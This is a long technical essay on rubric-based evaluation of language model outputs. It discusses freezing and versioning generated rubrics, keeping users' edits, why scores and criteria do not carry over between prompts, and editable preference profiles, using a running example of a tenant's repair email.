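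*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a system that formalises freezing for tasks such as essay marking. A model turns a general rubric into a detailed package with a checklist, descriptions of each score level and rules about what counts as evidence. The system uses the same package for every essay in the task and saves it with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character would almost certainly change the hash, so anyone can check whether two essays were marked against identical text.

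RULERS is consistent because it uses one locked package throughout, so it doesn't depend on the model writing the same package twice. Locking a package doesn't show whether it is good, so an operator should have somebody review it first. A later edit would need a new package with its own hash.

The hash covers the rubric but not the judge. Nagl proposes fixing the judge's version as well, which makes sense given how much GPT-5.4's scores moved when only its reasoning effort changed. Each score's record should probably include the rubric version, judge model and judge settings. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested this arrangement across different exam scripts and versions.

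Another remedy is to generate several rubrics and average their scores. If the variation between rubrics is independent, averaging four halves the standard deviation, from 0.081 to about 0.041. That would give an operator a steadier score, but one still too noisy to reliably detect the effect of an edit worth 0.05. For that effect to be twice the standard deviation of the difference between the averages, the system would need about 21 rubrics before the edit and 21 after it. At $0.25 each, checking one small change would cost more than $10, whereas freezing the original rubric would cost almost nothing.

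Averaging also makes editing harder. Four rubrics of ten criteria each give the tenant 40 items to read, many of them near-duplicates. If she edits a criterion in only one of the four, her edit has a quarter of its intended effect. Averaging also can't restore a requirement that the generator left out of all four rubrics.

In an earlier trial on 44 tasks, Gerek and colleagues compared rubrics averaging 10.4 and 22.8 criteria. The longer rubrics were no better at separating patches that pass the tests from patches that fail. The researchers didn't regenerate the rubrics, so the trial doesn't show whether a single longer rubric would vary less.

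Operators could also make the generator choose words less randomly. Its rubrics would probably vary less, but each would still be one sample from the possible criteria, and a small change to the request could produce a different rubric.

A sensible compromise would be to generate several draft rubrics, merge them into one short list, let the user edit it, and then freeze it. Criteria that appear in most of the drafts are probably safe to keep. A criterion that appears only once may be a guess or a useful addition, so the interface could offer it as a suggestion.

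### What should happen to the user's edit

The system may sometimes need to write a new rubric, for example because the tenant adds that the boiler is also leaking or the operator upgrades the generator. If the new rubric replaces the old one, "asks for repair by 14 November" could turn back into "asks for repair by a date", and the tenant might not notice.

One option is to pass her edit to the generator as an instruction. Gerek and colleagues' prompt has an optional field for such feedback. The field tells the agent that a reviewer found its previous rubric defective and that the new one should address the reviewer's comments. The study doesn't report how well this works. Even if the generator follows the feedback, it can reword her criterion or change the rest of the list.

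It would be safer to store her edits separately and copy them into the new rubric word for word. The system would then have to handle a few complications:

- **Duplicates:** The new list may contain "gives a deadline for the repair" beside her own criterion about 14 November, so the system should remove the generated version.
- **Deletions:** If she deleted a criterion, the generator may write it again. The system needs to remember what she removed and recognise it in different words.
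- **Weights:** A criterion with a weight of 3 counts for 30% of the score when the weights add up to 10, but only 18% when they add up to 17. If she chose its importance deliberately, the system should preserve the percentage.
- **Outdated edits:** If the landlord moves the repair to 21 November, her old criterion is wrong. The system should ask her about it when the request changes in a way that affects it.

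Copying the wording keeps the criterion, but the operator may also have changed the judge. The system could therefore check that a test draft asking for repair by 21 November still fails under the old deadline. It could also score her current email with both rubrics and show her which criteria caused any difference in the scores.

For most users, the best default is probably to freeze the rubric once they edit it and write a new one only when they ask or the request changes substantially. An automatic upgrade to a better generator could wait until the next email. If the tenant asks for a new rubric, the system should show her which criteria are new, which were removed and which are hers before using the rubric to choose a draft.

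## Why criteria and scores do not carry over from one prompt to another

If the generator always wrote the same rubric for the same request, and the judge always gave the same verdicts, the tenant could edit her heater rubric without worrying that the rest of it would change. But her edits would still apply to only one email. When she asks for something else, the system writes different criteria, so her old preferences may be of little use and her old scores may not be comparable with the new ones.

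### Settings with nothing to act on

The tenant raised the weight of "is under 120 words" from 0.1 to 0.4 because she likes short answers. Now she asks how to explain vaccines to her six-year-old, and the generator writes this rubric.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that a vaccine helps the body learn to fight a germ | 0.4 |
| Uses words a six-year-old knows | 0.3 |
| Admits that the injection may hurt for a moment | 0.2 |
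| Invites the child to ask questions | 0.1 |

None of these criteria concerns length, so her weight of 0.4 doesn't apply to any of them. The system could apply it to the most similar criterion, probably the one about simple words. But that could make the explanation longer, since describing antibodies to a child takes more words than naming them. The system could also copy the 120-word limit into the new rubric, although she chose that number for a landlord. If it does neither and the answer is long, she can't tell whether the policy failed to follow her setting or the judge never checked it.

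Operators would have the same difficulty. Gunjal and colleagues published two example rubrics, one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient and another for whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. Each has seven criteria, and no criterion appears in both. The boric acid rubric includes an optional "Enhanced Detail" criterion, which rewards extra examples. An operator who wanted more detailed answers could raise its weight, but the dosing rubric has no such criterion.

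The two rubrics share importance labels, so the operator might try changing a label instead, for example by making every "Pitfall" count double. Both pitfalls have a weight of −1 in the published lists, but the dosing pitfall describes a mistake (not mentioning the risks of correcting the patient's acidity too quickly), while the boric acid pitfall describes avoiding one. Taken literally, doubling the weights would penalise the mistake more heavily in the dosing question but penalise correct answers more heavily in the boric acid question. Making both weights positive would fix the boric acid question but reward the mistake in the dosing question.

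Even when two rubrics contain the same criterion, its share of the score depends on the other criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5 and divides each rating by the sum of the rubric's ratings. If a user rated "is brief" 5 in every rubric, its weight would be 0.42 in a rubric whose ratings add up to 12, but 0.14 in one whose ratings add up to 35.

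### The same word for different tests

Some criteria do appear in many rubrics, especially broad ones such as "is clear" and "is complete". What they test depends on the request.

| Request | What "clear" could mean | What "complete" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the landlord | He can tell what to repair | It gives the fault, the address and a date |
| Vaccines for a six-year-old | She can follow it | It covers the main idea and little else |
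| Summary of a lease for a solicitor | It uses legal terms exactly | It covers every clause that could cost money |

If the tenant doubles the weight of "complete" for every prompt, the lease summary may improve, but the vaccine explanation could get worse because a judge might mark it down for leaving out side effects and immune cells.

The meaning of a criterion can depend on the intended reader, even when the topic stays the same. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns documents into training questions with rubrics. It can use the same medical article to write a question for a doctor, a psychology student or a family caregiver. Each needs a different depth and style of answer, so the criterion "clear" would mean something different for each.

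Shan and Shao make a similar point about "helpfulness", which they say depends heavily on a user's unstated circumstances. They also describe how a criterion's meaning can shift during training while its wording stays the same, which they call "semantic drift". To detect it, they propose having the judge score a fixed set of responses at the start of training and again later:

drift = 1 − correlation(later scores, original scores)

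They haven't tested this measure. It also couldn't show whether "clear" means the same thing for two different prompts, because it requires the same responses both times, and an email about a heater doesn't answer a question about vaccines. Somebody would have to read the judge's verdicts for both prompts and decide whether it applied the word in the same way.

Writing a criterion more precisely makes it clearer but also ties it to one prompt. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a system whose criteria changed during training from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The second version is much easier for a judge to check, but it is useless for any other problem.

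Criteria based on an outside standard are an exception. In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria drawn from the task, which are valid only within that task, from criteria drawn from sources such as laws and financial guidelines, which stay the same across tasks. "States the landlord's repair duties correctly" would mean much the same in every housing question from the same country. No law or guideline fixes the meaning of the tenant's preferences about tone and length.

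### Why 0.68 may be no better than 0.60

Suppose a draft scores 0.60, and the generator adds a criterion with a weight of 0.25 that every draft passes, such as "mentions the heater". The weights now add up to 1.25, so the system divides by that to make them sum to 1 again:

(0.60 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.68

The draft hasn't changed, but its score has risen by 0.08. If every draft had failed the new criterion, the score would have fallen to 0.60 / 1.25 = 0.48.

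Easy criteria are common. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 25,020 criteria for 2,082 medical conversations and had a small model answer each conversation eight times. About 42% of the criteria were met by roughly three quarters or more of the answers. If one request happens to get more easy criteria than another, its answers will score higher even if they are no better.

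This makes a fixed pass mark unreliable. If an operator sends back any draft that scores below 0.65, the draft in the example fails with the original rubric and passes with the longer one. The tenant could also misread her scores, for example by assuming that a vaccine explanation with 0.68 is better than an email with 0.60.

Averages have a related problem. Suppose an operator compares two models on two prompts, then adds the easy criterion to the first prompt's rubric.

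| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Prompt 1 with the easy criterion | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| New average | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Model B has now overtaken Model A, although neither model wrote anything new. The easy criterion shrinks the gap between the models on Prompt 1 from 0.20 to 0.16, so Prompt 1 has less influence on the average. With hundreds of prompts, such effects may partly cancel out, but they won't if one kind of request regularly gets easier criteria.

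On Prompt 1 itself, A still beats B, because a criterion that both responses meet can't change which one wins. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rubric scores determine which of two responses is better when both are scored with the same rubric.

Researchers can therefore train models on per-prompt rubrics without making the totals comparable. Gunjal, Li and Wang and their colleagues all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares responses to the same prompt. As *MatrixReward* (2026) sets out, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

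Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

If three responses score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, this gives 1, 0 and −1. With the easy criterion, they score 0.68, 0.60 and 0.52, and the formula again gives 1, 0 and −1. (In practice, the formula adds a tiny number to s to avoid dividing by zero.)

But GRPO's values can't replace the scores on a user's screen. If all three drafts were terrible, the least terrible would still get 1.

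Some training steps compare totals between prompts. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided training on easy conversations by keeping only the 1,403 of 2,082 on which the small model met at most 75% of the criteria on average. A conversation with ten criteria, of which the model met 72% on average, would have been kept. Adding two criteria that every answer met would have raised the average to about 77% and excluded the conversation.

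### What normalising the scores can fix

Gunjal and colleagues say that dividing by the total weight makes rewards "comparable across prompts" with different numbers of criteria or different weights. The division puts scores on the same scale, so a long rubric can't produce a score of 40 while a short one stops at 5. But it doesn't make the rubrics equally hard. The rise from 0.60 to 0.68 happened even with this kind of division.

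In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, some criteria have negative weights, so the lowest possible score also varies from one prompt to another. Suppose the worst possible response scores −0.5 on one rubric and 0 on another, and the best scores 1 on both. A response halfway between worst and best would score 0.25 on the first and 0.5 on the second. PRBench proposes adjusting each score by the lowest one its rubric allows. This stops the average from falling just because somebody has added more negative criteria or rewritten positive ones as negatives. The adjustment wouldn't help with "mentions the heater", which leaves the lowest and highest possible scores at 0 and 1.

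*MetaRubric* keeps some easy criteria from raising scores. Its formula subtracts points for making a mistake but adds none for avoiding it. If the generator added "doesn't threaten the landlord" to the example and every draft complied, the draft's score would stay at 0.60. Adding "mentions the heater" would still raise it to 0.68, because that criterion rewards something the draft does.

Other methods avoid comparing rubric totals across prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales the scores for each criterion among responses to the same prompt. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gets its main reward from comparing pairs of responses. For its two small bonuses, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation within each training batch, because its rewards have different scales for different prompts.

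Counting criteria isn't a reliable way to correct for difficulty either. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that rewards should account for complexity because prompts with more criteria are usually harder to evaluate. That may be true on average, but a generator can also lengthen a rubric with criteria that every response passes.

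A system could instead score several ordinary drafts with each rubric and tell the tenant how hers compares, for example that it scored higher than seven of the eight. An easy criterion wouldn't affect that result, but the quality of the other drafts would.

### Five hundred criteria to review

Suppose the tenant makes 50 requests and checks every rubric herself. If each rubric has ten criteria, she has 500 to review. Ten is realistic, since Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, Li and colleagues' about 11 and Wang and colleagues' about 12. The criteria that Wang and colleagues analysed averaged 13 words each in their main version, so 500 would come to about 6,500 words. At ten seconds per criterion, the review would take her nearly an hour and a half, even if she changed nothing.

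The user would have less to review if the same criteria kept coming back, because she could approve "is polite" once and the system could remember her answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often criteria recur. They took about 2,400 criteria for 200 medical cases from each of two versions of their generator. Both versions used DeepSeek-R1, but only one retrieved similar cases, along with the criteria physicians had written for them, to use as examples.

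For each criterion, the researchers looked for the most similar one from a different case. They measured similarity by comparing the words and two-word phrases in the two criteria, ignoring common words such as "the". Similarity is 0 if the criteria share none of these and 1 if they share all of them.

| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the closest match | 0.185 | 0.237 |
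| Criteria with a match above 0.5 | 1.29% | 6.38% |
| Criteria with a match above 0.7 | 0.25% | 2.45% |
| Criteria with a match above 0.85 (near-duplicates) | 0.08% | 1.29% |

Near-duplicates were about 16 times rarer with retrieval. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only about two near-duplicates with retrieval (0.08% of 2,400 criteria), compared with about 31 without it. Near-duplicates were also rarer with retrieval at the lower thresholds. The instructions for the retrieval version partly explain this result, since they ask for new criteria tailored to the case and forbid copying.

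Wang and colleagues count having fewer repeated criteria as a gain, and for training it probably is. A model trained on rubrics generated with retrieval scored 17.89 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, compared with 10.69 for one trained on rubrics generated without it and about 7 for the untrained model. But retrieval also gave the generator physicians' criteria to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing repetition.

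Because criteria rarely repeat, a user's decision about one rarely applies to another. Without retrieval, the generator wrote "Uses clear and concise language" for many cases. A user who wanted shorter medical advice could have raised that criterion's weight once for all of them, although its meaning would still have varied. A generator that replaces it with something specific to each patient may produce a better reward, but the user would have to find and edit a different criterion every time. If the tenant's 500 criteria repeated at the same rates, she could expect six or seven near-duplicates without retrieval and probably none with it, so she would have little to reuse in either case.

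The measure counts only shared wording, so it misses criteria that mean the same thing in different words, such as "asks how long the pain has lasted" and "checks the duration of symptoms." *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) mentions a study that grouped HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria into a shared set of 29. Much of what the criteria test therefore recurs, but a user who sees one rubric at a time would have to notice the repetition herself.

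### What per-prompt criteria do better

Developers could easily avoid these problems by using the same rubric for every prompt, but they have good reasons not to. Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than models trained with per-prompt rubrics, because the generic criteria missed what particular prompts needed and the mistakes that responses often made. But some of the advantage may come from the reference answers to each question, which the generator had when it wrote the per-prompt rubrics and which the fixed list lacked. In a separate test, training with generated rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 35.9% when the generator had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't.

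There is less evidence on judging accuracy. Gunjal and colleagues cite a study of automatic code grading in which question-specific rubrics made a judge more accurate and consistent than a general checklist did. Qian and colleagues compared per-prompt rubrics with no rubric, using six sets of response pairs. Rubrics written from the request alone improved accuracy on three sets and reduced it on the other three. Their method, which tests possible criteria on sample responses, improved accuracy on all six sets by 1.2 to 10.1 percentage points.

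The quality of per-prompt rubrics varies so much that a typical one may not help. In *C2* (2026), a judge model based on Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a randomly chosen one. Its accuracy was 74.7% with rubrics rated high quality and 49.3% with those rated low quality. A person can review a static rubric once and remove the bad criteria, but few users would do that for every prompt.

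A static rubric can also work outside the field it came from. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived one general set of criteria from people's preferences between chatbot responses. These criteria improved a judge's results by 2.60% on maths and 2.05% on code, although none of them mentioned either subject. They barely changed the judge's results on safety-related requests (−0.07%), which may need more specific criteria.

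Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same questions with two kinds of reward. One used a separate rubric for each question, and the other applied general criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity to every question.

| Benchmark | Per-prompt rubrics | General rubric |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 49.36 | 49.00 |
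| GSM8K (maths) | 86.96 | 86.05 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 34.76 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 63.16 | 61.90 |
| HealthBench (health) | 41.45 | 45.97 |
| WritingBench (writing) | 38.24 | 39.19 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 54.88 | 45.66 |
| Average | 52.69 | 51.79 |

Per-prompt rubrics did slightly better on average, but only because of IFEval, where they led by 9.22 points. Without it, the general rubric would be ahead by about half a point. IFEval tests requirements such as keywords, formats and lengths, which differ from one request to the next and which a general list can't specify. The general rubric did better on health and writing, where the same broad qualities matter in many answers. These results come from only one small model, and its per-prompt rubrics again drew on material that the general rubric lacked. Still, the tenant's repair date is much like an IFEval instruction,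 so her email probably needs its own criterion for the date, though there is much weaker evidence that it needs a new one for politeness.

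## Ways to give users settings that stay the same across prompts

The tenant's deadline for the heater repair applies to only one email, but she probably wants all her letters to be short and firm. A system could store those lasting preferences and generate only the other criteria for each request. To be useful as settings, the stored preferences would have to keep the same meaning over time, and she would need a way to compare how well different responses followed them.

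### Separating general principles from the rules of one request

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for generating rubrics with two kinds of criterion. A "hard rule" preserves an explicit demand in the request, such as a word limit or a name. A "principle" is a general quality, such as clarity or sound reasoning, stated without reference to the topic. Under the prompt, criteria should suit other requests where possible, and topical details are allowed only in hard rules that need them. In the heater rubric, "asks for repair by 14 November" would be a hard rule and "is clear" would be a principle.

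The tenant could save her principles and let the generator write new hard rules each time. But this prompt gives the generator only the request, and the generator writes both the principles and the hard rules from scratch. It may write "is clear" today and "is well organised" tomorrow. Either would suit many requests, but somebody has to store it for it to stay the same across prompts.

The labels are also an unreliable guide to which criteria are worth storing. In the paper's sample evaluation of an arithmetic answer, the hard rule is that the response must directly address the question, which would suit almost any request. In another sample, about the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MADAM", one of the principles, judging by the evaluator's comments, is about whether the response recognises that the repeated letters are identical. An interface that saved only the criteria labelled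 "principle" would keep the one about repeated letters and discard the one about addressing the question.

Other researchers use the same two labels for different distinctions. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which supplied the training data for Yuan and colleagues' judge, bans topical details more strictly. Liu and colleagues use principles to break ties, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the labels to decide how to score a criterion.

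| Source | Hard rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics* | An explicit requirement of the request | A universal quality that mentions no specific facts, names or topics |
| Liu and colleagues | Something a response objectively passes or fails | A subjective quality, for use only when the hard rules can't separate two responses |
| *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* | A non-negotiable requirement | A quality that a response can have to some degree |

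Under the last definition, "explains how cold the flat has become" could be a principle, even though it would be useless for a birthday invitation. An operator who wants to offer principles as settings therefore needs to check which definition of "principle" the generator uses.

But general criteria can be too vague. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) forbids abstract criteria that depend on the grader's own knowledge, and requires each criterion to contain every detail the grader needs. A saved criterion such as "is firm" would break that rule and, like "clear" and "complete", could mean something different in each letter.

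General principles may also count for less. Yuan and colleagues' judge first picks the most important objective criterion as a "gatekeeper". Its instructions exclude subjective criteria, such as writing clearly or having a professional tone, which are the kind of preference people might want to keep across prompts. The instructions don't include weights, so the tenant couldn't compensate by giving "is firm" a higher weight.

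This judge responds to edits. Yuan and colleagues took 398 pairs of responses and had another model either reword one criterion in each rubric or change its meaning to favour a particular response. Changing the meaning raised the log-odds of the judge choosing that response by an average of 4.58, enough to move an undecided judge from a 50% probability of choosing it to about 99%. Rewording had a much smaller effect. However, the changes in meaning were designed to favour one response, and an average shift doesn't show how many choices changed. To show that an edited principle could work as a lasting setting, researchers would also need to test whether it has a similar effect on many different requests.

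The tenant would see less of this judge's work than usual, because the judge saves time by reasoning in sequences of numbers instead of words and outputs only its choice. A separate model can then reconstruct a verdict for each criterion. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the reconstructed verdicts were almost always right, but the number sequences were derived from another model's written evaluations, not produced by the judge itself.

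### A rubric for the person

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, write a rubric for each person instead of each request. Their system, PARL, learns it from things the person has written. They argue that such a rubric must meet three requirements:

- **Representativeness:** It covers the main preferences that show in the person's past writing.
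- **User-consistency:** Each criterion holds throughout that writing, not just in one text.
- **Discriminativeness:** It can tell the person's own writing from a good imitation by a model.

A rubric could easily meet the first two without the third. For example, "Uses complete sentences" might describe every email the tenant has sent, but it also describes most of other people's emails.

PARL tries to meet the requirements as follows:

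1. The generator, Qwen3-8B, reads a sample of the person's past writing and proposes criteria, each about a single trait.
2. A judge checks every criterion against every text in the sample. The system keeps a criterion only if the share of texts that meet it reaches a threshold, which can be as high as 100%.
3. During training, the system scores another text by the same person and several models' imitations of it. The generator gets a higher reward when the real text beats the imitations by more.

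A text's score S is the average of its scores on the individual criteria, which all have equal weight. The part of the reward that compares the real text y with the imitations y′ is

Γ = ∏ σ(κ · (S(y) − S(y′)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how sharply it responds. Suppose κ is 10 and there are two imitations. If the real text scores 0.2 higher than one and ties with the other, the two factors are about 0.88 and 0.5, and their product, Γ, is about 0.44. One convincing imitation is therefore enough to cut the reward substantially, so the generator has to find criteria that distinguish the real text from every imitation.

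Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. The table gives the share of texts that met every criterion in the person's rubric, for the version of PARL that also rewards rubrics the real text satisfies.

| | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own text | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
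| Simplest baseline | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |
| People who got a usable rubric | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The rubrics rejected most text from the simplest baseline, but the best imitations passed nearly as often as the real text. The gap was 7.8 percentage points for Reddit posts and only about 2 for headlines. Training the generator still helped a lot. Without training, it produced a usable rubric for only 49% to 75% of people, and the best imitation passed slightly more often than the real text on two of the three tasks.

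Qiu and colleagues also trained the generator without the discriminating reward, rewarding it only for criteria that the real text satisfied. Almost every Amazon review then passed, whoever or whatever had written it. When they didn't check criteria against past texts, the gap for Amazon reviews fell from 2.6 points to 1.1, and the share of people with a usable rubric fell from 99.3% to 90.5%.

With a rubric like this, the tenant could read and correct her settings once, then use them for all her emails. Her scores would also be easier to compare. If two emails each met eight of the same ten criteria, a score of 0.8 would mean roughly the same for both, although some requests may make the criteria easier to meet. She couldn't compare her scores with another user's, because his rubric would be different.

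It's less clear whether the rubric would work for other kinds of writing. Qiu and colleagues took a generator trained on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, and found that its skill at writing personal rubrics carried over well to reviews of CDs and vinyl. But it wrote new rubrics for new people from their own music reviews, so the result doesn't show that criteria learned from the tenant's emails would suit an explanation of vaccines.

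Past writing also records what people did, which may differ from what they want. If the tenant has apologised in every email to her landlord, PARL could make "apologises for the trouble" a criterion just when she has decided to be firmer. A strict threshold can cause the opposite error, because one long complaint would be enough to remove "is under 120 words" even if she almost always prefers short emails.

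She could fix both if she could edit the rubric. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only users can ultimately define their own preferences, that PARL works less well when it has little history to learn from, and that it treats preferences as fixed. They say people can audit the rubrics, but their main results measure how well the rubrics recognise a person's writing. Researchers would have to ask users to find out whether they agree with their rubrics or can improve them.

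### Profiles that people can correct

Most evidence on correcting stored preferences comes from recommender systems, which choose things like films and videos. These systems usually represent a user's tastes as numbers that people can't interpret. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argues for replacing the numbers with a short plain-language summary that the user can edit. The system has to apply a summary such as "likes crime dramas, dislikes gore" to each new film, much as a judge would have to apply the tenant's general preferences to each new email, though the summary isn't a rubric.

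In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe a profile of this kind that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. A language model infers a user's interests from recent activity, and the system checks that the activity supports them. Users see some of these interests and can add or remove entries. The system stores these edits separately and gives them priority over anything it infers later, so a routine update can't undo them. The tenant's edits would need the same protection each time the generator wrote a new rubric.

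People seem able to judge entries like these. In Meta's review, 393 users gave 7,261 ratings and considered about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate, leaving roughly one in nine for users to correct. However, the system displays only part of the profile, so users couldn't judge the rest.

In a randomised experiment, Meta also removed parts of the system one after another and measured the share of newly added interests that led to at least one matching video later the same day. Removing the extra ranking credit for new interests lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved places near the top lowered it by another 11.1, and removing the dedicated search for matching videos lowered it by another 13.7. The size of the drop attributed to each part depends on the order of removal. Still, saving an edit clearly wasn't enough by itself; the system also had to find matching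 videos and show them to the user. Similarly, a saved preference for firm letters would do little if the policy never wrote a firm draft.

Edits can also change a system's predictions without changing what it recommends. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated a 2024 study of a system that predicts film ratings from a plain-language profile. They largely reproduced its accuracy, then tested their own edits. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers and had the model rate 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime.

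The predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the genres. Crime films went from 28% to 30% of the top 50, which is one extra film. Mamie and van den Bergh also altered the model's internal representation of the profile directly. The probability of crime, as estimated from this representation by a simple classifier, rose from 6% to 100%, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places on average in the list of 330.

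The researchers blame the training method. The model had learned to predict ratings only for films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it could do well by learning which users rate generously and which films are popular with their viewers, without learning which films suit which users. When given both titles and descriptions, it did no better than chance at picking out a film the user had reviewed from 99 others. An older method trained to rank films did much better. The researchers conclude that this kind of profile lets users control "how generously they are modeled", not what the system recommends. In their closing section, they say that users can steer predictions by editing the profile, but their experiments don't support this.

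The same thing could happen with rubrics, because a setting that raises every draft's score equally doesn't change which draft the system sends.

Requests to avoid something can even backfire. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) simulated profile edits that asked for more or less of a genre, or of content that some viewers find upsetting, such as a dog dying. In one system, a language model scored each film against the edited profile. The other ranked films by how similar their descriptions were to the profile. The table shows how much the edits changed the probability that a film with the feature would rank above a film without it.

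| Ranking method | "Show more" | "Show less" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Similarity to the profile | +0.064 | +0.047 |

With the similarity method, asking to see less of something moved it up the list. This is probably because a profile that says "does not want to see mystery movies" is more similar to mystery films than one that doesn't mention them. The language model moved films in the right direction, but not far. A request to see less would have lowered a probability of 50% to about 47%. Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and newer ones might do better. An operator who used text similarity to match saved preferences to new criteria would need to watch for the same mistake with a setting like "no bullet points".

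A good edit should also leave other preferences unchanged. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested this by adding or removing a preferred colour or category in profiles of H&M clothing customers. According to two judge models, at least 98% of the edits preserved everything else in the profile. That is encouraging for a system that rewrites a saved profile on the user's behalf, but the test covered only the profile's text, not the clothes recommended from it.

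*TEARS* (2024) separates three reasons for editing a profile: to correct a large error, to adjust a detail, or to give an instruction for a particular situation. Rubric editors could similarly separate changes for one situation from lasting ones. When the tenant makes one email more formal, the interface could let her choose between "this email only" and "all my emails".

### One profile, adjusted for each task

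A small study suggests that people may like having one profile that allows exceptions. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates interactive pages, such as a trip planner, and prompts users for input on choices it has made, for example by showing alternative layouts or putting a question mark beside an inferred detail. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. Three of them then used it for their own tasks over three or four days, in six or seven sessions each.

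From these sessions, the system built a profile of how each of the three liked to be asked questions, including how often, how noticeably and how insistently. All three broadly agreed with their profiles and wanted to keep a single profile across all tasks, adjusting it where necessary. One, for example, wanted more questions for research but fewer when he preferred the system to decide. They also preferred setting these general qualities with six sliders to choosing individual techniques from a checklist, which one called "extra effort".

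The profile covered how to ask questions, not what the finished pages should be like. In the twelve-person study, Kim and colleagues found little sign that preferences about the pages carried over from one page to the next. One participant, for example, chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next. But the tasks differed so much that only six pairs of choices could be compared, so the study could easily have missed a lasting preference. Preferences about being asked questions were more consistent, and people who welcomed questions in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third (a correlation of 0.69).

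The tenant might therefore be happy to set "ask me before guessing a date" once for everything but still want to choose the tone each time. Three volunteers are far too few to settle this, and one setting (how finished a page should look when the system asks about it) was still changing in the fifth session for one of them and in the seventh for another.

### Saved rubrics in products

Some products already let developers, rather than end users, reuse rubrics. Google Cloud's evaluation service, for example, lets them reuse static rubrics and adaptive (per-prompt) rubrics they have reviewed.

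A developer can compare two models fairly by reusing adaptive rubrics, because both models are graded on the same prompts with the same criteria. Only a static rubric would cover prompts outside the original set. With either kind of rubric, the model's users get settings only if the developer builds an interface for them.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio Kit, a set of tools for people who build and test AI agents, also has reusable rubrics. Its users refine a rubric by comparing a model's grades with human grades. If a support manager gives a reply a low grade for being curt and the model gives it a high one, the rubric may need a clearer description of a courteous reply. This is a sensible way to improve a rubric that will grade thousands of replies, and it tests how the model applies the wording. But the refined rubric reflects the graders' preferences, and a customer who likes curt replies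 has no say in it.

The reusable rubric files in Anthropic's Outcomes and the trained writing styles of Configurable Preference Tuning also give developers stable settings. A user with her own preferences would need a second layer of criteria, applied on top of the operator's fixed ones. Freezing her rubric would keep her criteria for one request but wouldn't supply any for the next.

### Checking what a setting turned into

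A judge can't reliably check a saved preference like "keep it brief" until the system turns it into a criterion for each new request. The generator may leave the preference out, choose an unreasonable limit, or give it so little weight that it never affects which draft wins. It may also apply the preference where it does harm, for example by penalising a lease summary for covering every clause. None of these errors would change the setting the user sees.

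A system could make these errors easier to spot by labelling each criterion with the setting that produced it. Meta's system similarly gives each interest a permanent identity and uses it to track which videos match. For the tenant, the display might look like this.

| Request | Criterion from "keep it brief" | Share of score |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the landlord | Is under 120 words | 15% |
| Vaccines for a six-year-old | Has no more than six short sentences | 15% |
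| Lease summary for a solicitor | None: the request asks for every clause | 0% |

The third row is useful because the tenant otherwise wouldn't see that brevity doesn't apply to the lease. She may agree with that, or she may want the summary to cover each clause in one sentence. She can also correct the second row if six sentences seem too many for a child.

To produce this table reliably, the system should first write the criteria for the request without seeing her settings. A second step would then turn each setting into a criterion or give a reason for leaving it out. If one call did both, switching "brief" on or off might also change unrelated criteria. With two steps, the system can keep the rest of the rubric fixed and show her exactly what the setting added.

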